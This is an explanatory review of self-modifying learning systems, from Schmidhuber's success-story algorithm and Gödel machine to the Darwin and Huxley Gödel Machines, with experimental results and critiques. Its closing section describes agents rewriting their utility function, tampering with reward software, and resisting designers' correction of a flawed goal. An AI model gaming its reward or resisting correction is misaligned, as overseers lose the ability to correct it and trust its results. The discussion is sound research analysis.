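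At first, the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average length of a trial fell by a factor of 60, to about 5,000 cycles (the mean of four simulations). Several variants of Q-learning failed on the task. The result is impressive for such simple instructions, although some of them made the task much easier by letting an agent turn directly towards its key, its door or the goal once it had sensed them.

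In another experiment, three agents chased each other. Each received 1 unit for catching its prey and lost 1 for being caught, so their rewards always added up to zero. Even so, the stacks of all three tended to grow. Schmidhuber and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were finding better and better strategies. They may well have been, but growing stacks do not prove it, because each agent measures its reward rate from its own starting times. All three can therefore satisfy the success-story criterion at once if their past periods of low reward came at different times.

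### A later comparison with deep learning

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* compares incremental self-improvement with a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network with memory. The researchers created ten easy mazes, with shortest routes of 4 to 8 steps, and ten difficult ones, with shortest routes of 11 to 30. The learner returned to a start position after reaching the goal but received no signal that a trial had ended. It ran for 5 million steps in an easy maze and 80 million in a difficult one.

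The researchers also built self-modifying policies that could consult and change a neural network. One used a small network of fixed size, and another used a DRQN. A third could add nodes and connections to its network, and its results were similar to those of the fixed-size version. The table shows the average reward rate over the learner's whole life as a percentage of the best possible rate.

| Learner | Easy, fixed start | Easy, random start | Difficult, fixed start | Difficult, random start |
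|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 4.6 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Incremental self-improvement | 31.3 | 28.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Self-modifying policy with small network | 32.5 | 30.8 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| DRQN | 61.5 | 57.2 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| Self-modifying policy with DRQN | 59.2 | 54.2 | 31.0 | 36.1 |

In the difficult mazes, incremental self-improvement earned only about twice as much reward as random moves. It usually learned only to prefer one direction. DRQN did far better on average but often got stuck. It earned nothing in 20% to 24% of 10,000-step intervals, compared with 3% to 5% for the self-modifying policy with a DRQN. This policy learned to rely on the network near the goal and to ignore it in side corridors, where the network chose poor actions. Its average reward was not significantly different from that of DRQN alone.

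The comparison counts only moves, whereas the original method also counts computation time. In the difficult mazes, most runs of the self-modifying policies without a DRQN took 20 to 60 hours, while the DRQN runs took 40 to 50 days. Incremental self-improvement therefore earned at least as much reward per hour of computing as DRQN. This result depends on the hardware and the code, and random moves might do even better by this measure. The DRQN design dates from 2015, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would compare with current ones.

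### Did the learners learn to learn?

Whether self-modifying policies learn to learn depends partly on the definition. In an endnote to their article, Schmidhuber and colleagues require a method that measures how early learning affects later learning and uses the measurements to select learning strategies. The success-story algorithm is built to do this. Their chapter on self-modifying policies has a more demanding definition, which requires that experience can improve the initial learning algorithm itself. Whether experience did improve it in the experiments is an empirical question.

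Some of the evidence comes from how often the learner changed itself. In the function experiment, the frequency of IncProb rose sharply soon after the start and fell towards the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues interpret this as the learner first discovering that self-modification was useful and later that there was little left to learn. A simpler explanation for the fall is that the solution by then occupied the program cells that the pointer visited, with probabilities mostly above 0.97, which left little room for IncProb. The early rise is more suggestive, because IncProb earns no reward by itself. However, a change that made IncProb more frequent may have been kept only because later gains were credited to it.

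More frequent self-modification does not necessarily improve learning. In the 2019 maze study, the researchers gave the learner ten extra copies of each instruction for changing probabilities, which made self-modification much more frequent from the start. For incremental self-improvement, *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* reports slightly better results in both random-start conditions, no difference in difficult mazes with a fixed start, and worse results in easy mazes with a fixed start (31.3% of the optimum, compared with 36.2% without the extra copies).

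The targets of the surviving changes are another clue. At one point in the 30-variable task, 167 changes were on the stack. Schmidhuber reports that five of them altered the probability of the 1994 counterpart of IncProb in one program cell, and that eight altered the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. He interprets such changes as possible cases of learning how to learn. However, 167 changes spread evenly over 19 possible numbers would put about nine on each, so eight changes to EndSelfMod are no more than expected by chance. The five changes to a single cell are harder to attribute to chance, but many of the other surviving changes were also concentrated in a few cells.

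The maze researchers argue that learning to learn took place in the difficult mazes because, after an initial phase, the learners made lasting changes at an increasing rate. The effect was strongest in the policy with a DRQN, which at its peak made nearly 700 lasting changes per interval, compared with 5 to 15 for incremental self-improvement. But the DRQN's ordinary training improved the network without going through the success-story algorithm. If that training kept raising the reward rate, even useless changes to the policy could pass the algorithm's test.

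Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that it is "quite difficult" to determine how much the learner used self-modification to improve self-modification. Disabling the self-modification instructions, as in 1994, cannot show this because it removes all learning. A better control would be a learner that can still change its policy but cannot change the probabilities of IncProb and EndSelfMod. If the unrestricted learner mastered new tasks faster, the advantage would have to come from learning when to change itself. None of these studies includes this control. Such a control also would not test whether the learner learned where to make changes, because the cells that hold IncProb's arguments also hold those of Add and Mul, so an experimenter cannot freeze them for IncProb alone.

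## The Gödel machine and later self-improving programs

The success-story algorithm can evaluate a change only after the learner has used it for a while. In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code but must first prove that the rewrite raises its expected reward. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

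Like the older learners, the Gödel machine has a self-modifying policy, but in *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) considers it "theoretically much more powerful". He adds that one of the older learners could serve as the Gödel machine's starting policy.

### How the Gödel machine works

Like EIRA's learner, the machine has a single life that ends at some time T. Its starting software has two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver that deals with the environment, which can be any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs. At time t, the machine's goal is to maximize its expected reward over the rest of its life,

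u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

Searching for proofs uses up part of that life, so u includes the cost of the search. The machine works as follows.

1. The designers give the machine a set of axioms. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what the starting software is, how rewards arise and what u is. They also contain the rules of arithmetic and probability and whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only that it follows one of many possible probability distributions.
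2. The proof searcher runs small programs that write proofs. Such a program can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or read part of the memory and add its contents as a theorem. It has no other way to add a line, so it cannot write an invalid proof. The searcher divides its time among these programs by Levin search.
3. The small program also writes a "switch program", which would carry out a rewrite.
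4. The searcher looks for a proof of the target theorem, which states that u will be higher if the machine starts the switch program at a certain time than if it keeps its present software and goes on searching.
5. When it finds such a proof in time, the machine runs the switch program. This may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms, but not the parts of memory that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

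### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal," meaning that starting the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

The Gödel machine accepts the first rewrite that passes its test. The test compares switching now with continuing to search, and the value of searching includes every better rewrite that the search would find. Suppose that switching now would bring 500 units of reward over the rest of the machine's life. If further search would lead to a rewrite that brings the total to 600, the target theorem is false for the first rewrite and cannot be proved from true axioms. If the search would take so long that the total came to only 450, the machine may switch now. The 500 units include the effects of any later rewrites by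 the new software, so the same proof covers those too.

"Globally optimal" therefore has a narrow meaning. The theorem does not show that the new software is the best possible program, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful.

### One rewrite under both rules

Suppose a learner spends 50 steps planning each trip and 50 steps walking, and earns one unit of reward per trip. At t = 100,000 it has collected 1,000 units, and its life will end at t = 1,000,000. A rewrite would halve the planning time without changing the plans. Installing it takes 1,000 steps, during which the learner earns nothing.

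Under EIRA, the learner does not need to know how the planning works or how long it will live. It saves the old code, installs the new code and measures the reward. With no other surviving changes, it keeps the new code at a checkpoint only if the reward rate since the change exceeds 0.01, the rate before it. Exceeding that rate takes just over 4,000 steps because the learner first has to make up for the installation time, so an earlier checkpoint would undo a good change. With a bad change, the learner would lose reward until the next checkpoint.

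The Gödel machine decides whether a rewrite is worthwhile before installing it. It needs axioms from which it can prove that the new routine produces the same plans in half the time. With that routine, it would earn about 11,987 units over the rest of its life, compared with 9,000 if it never switched. It must also prove that it would not earn more by waiting for a better rewrite. That is easy here because the new software keeps the proof searcher and can still adopt any better rewrite it finds later. Schmidhuber points out that the machine need not calculate either total if it can prove which is higher.

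The proof becomes much harder if the new routine saves time by making rougher plans, because the routine's value then depends on how often rough plans fail in this environment. EIRA would try the routine and measure the result, while the Gödel machine would need enough axioms and observations to prove the routine's value before adopting it.

EIRA restores the old code automatically if a change fails its test. The Gödel machine can return to its old software only by proving that another rewrite is useful, and it may have overwritten the old code. But it can change far more of itself. EIRA's learner cannot alter the rule used to judge its changes, whereas the Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher, its target theorem and even its utility function if it proves that the replacement is better by the present standard.

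### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which Schmidhuber published between 2002 and 2004, came between these two designs. It applies Levin search to a sequence of problems and stores each successful program. On a new problem, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recently stored one and half on programs that start from scratch, though these may still copy or call stored programs. If a program of probability P solves the problem in t steps, the search succeeds within about 8t/P steps. Old solutions can therefore slow the search only by a limited factor, which adaptive Levin search does not guarantee. However, the method needs candidates that it can test quickly, and a learner with one life might need that whole life to test a single policy. The Gödel machine can use the method to search for proofs, because checking a proof is quick.

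### What the proofs depend on

The Gödel machine's advantage over EIRA depends on its axioms. The optimality theorem requires them to be consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. If an axiom wrongly states that a lever will always deliver reward, the machine may prove that it should delete everything except the code for pressing the lever. EIRA would detect that the reward had stopped. An observation that contradicts the axioms is worse, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, since an unlikely observation does not refute them.

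Useful rewrites may also lack a proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine ignores every improvement it cannot prove useful. One can even construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. Schmidhuber reasonably replies that many such results concern infinite sets of cases, while a real machine faces only a limited number of events. His argument that "humans cannot do much either" where no proof exists is less convincing, because engineers often improve programs by testing changes they cannot prove useful, and EIRA does the same.

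Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The obstacle is again the constant factor in Levin search, which is about 10^34 if the program that writes the proof has 20 instructions drawn from a set of 50. The machine could later rewrite its proof searcher to be faster, but it must find its first proof with the original searcher. Until then, it performs no better than its starting problem solver, which also has to share computing time with the search. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems the designers should supply as axioms to shorten the search.

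As of 2026, no one appears to have published a full implementation of the Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible one as "elusive" until capable language-model agents arrived, but the systems it then lists include the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proofs with tests. Schmidhuber's theorem therefore does not apply to that system, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the first practical Gödel machine based on a foundation model (a large pretrained model).

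Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use an intermediate standard of evidence. They accept a modification only if a statistical test supports it, and they limit the risk of error over the whole sequence of modifications, which EIRA does not. They acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than a proof and that stricter tests require more resources and reject more real improvements.

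### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up proofs because they considered them impossible in practice for the coding agents they wanted to improve, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. A new testing tool that seems certain to help such an agent may confuse the model. Better theorem provers would not solve this problem, because nobody has axioms that describe how a language model will respond to a new tool.

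The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it chooses a parent from the archive. A separate language model analyzes the parent's failures and proposes an improvement, which the parent then implements in a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it does not outperform its parent.

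Test scores instead affect which agents become parents. If an agent solves a share a of its tasks and already has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.100. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.119, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker, less explored agent.

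Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of reported problems in real Python projects, while Polyglot covers several programming languages. The language models themselves did not change. The table compares the best agent from the full system with those from three restricted versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
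|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent writes all the changes is close to the control that the 1990s experiments lacked. Its agents can improve at the tasks, but the agent that modifies them stays the same. The full system's lead of 10 or 11 percentage points suggests that improved agents also made better modifications. The evidence is limited because Zhang and colleagues give only one result for each restricted version. The full system also cost more to run on SWE-bench, about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for this control.

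Some of the measured gain comes from choosing the best of many agents by their scores on the same tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. The SWE-bench agent's improvements carried over well to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, and the starting agent solved 19.0%. The improvements found on Polyglot helped little with the same model, raising the score from 35.6% to 36.8%.

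Zhang and colleagues name Darwinian evolution as their inspiration and do not cite the success-story algorithm, so the resemblance is not evidence that their method derives from it. Both methods rely on a fixed procedure, outside the learner's control, that uses measured results. But EIRA has one current policy and one life, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can repeat its tests and return to any agent in the archive. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. Under EIRA, a checkpoint soon after such a drop could have undone the change before its benefits appeared.

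### Scoring an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score does not show how good its descendants will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) therefore judge an agent by the combined successes and failures of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 12 of 40, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 24 of 40. A's own score is higher, but B's clade has solved 53% of its tasks and A's only 37%, so their system is more likely to modify B next. The system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on its clade's record and modifies the agent with the highest number, which gives agents with little data a chance too.

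Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, EIRA evaluates a change by what follows from it, but EIRA follows only one continuation, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine can compare several branches from the same parent. Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describe the success-story algorithm as earlier work on self-improvement, but they present the Huxley-Gödel Machine as an approximation of the Gödel machine.

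They justify this with a theorem that a system that knew the true expected value of each clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that the system can repeat tests under the same conditions, that only the final agent's performance counts, and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, since his system has only one life and must spend resources searching for proofs. The real system can only estimate a clade's value from test results, and the theorem does not cover these estimates.

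Wang and colleagues compared their Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, which always modifies the best agent found so far. All three began with the same agent, which solved 40.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each was allowed 800 task evaluations. SICA reached 50.0%, but after 360 evaluations its queries repeatedly became too long for the language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%, a difference of only two tasks. The difference in computing time was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, although part of the saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

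A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent solved 40.1% of previously unused tasks from a related benchmark, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent with the same language model. This supports the claim that the system matched human designers on this kind of task, but not that it clearly surpassed them.

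### When the measure of success is wrong

Both proofs and tests rely on the reward or utility function measuring the right thing. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that can change its own utility function would keep it. In its example, a chess-playing agent can replace this function with one that always gives the highest value. If the agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, it makes the replacement. If it ignores how self-modification affects its later behaviour, it is indifferent to the replacement and may damage itself by accident. If it foresees these effects and judges them by its present utility function, it keeps its goal, because its future self would otherwise play worse chess. The Gödel machine is meant to work in this last way, and *Model-based Utility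 Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for another kind of agent. But such an agent would also preserve a badly chosen goal, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Their result also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess software that sends its rewards. EIRA does not prevent this either, because a change that raises reward through tampering passes its test. Benchmarks have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests leave out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the agents steadily worse in that respect.
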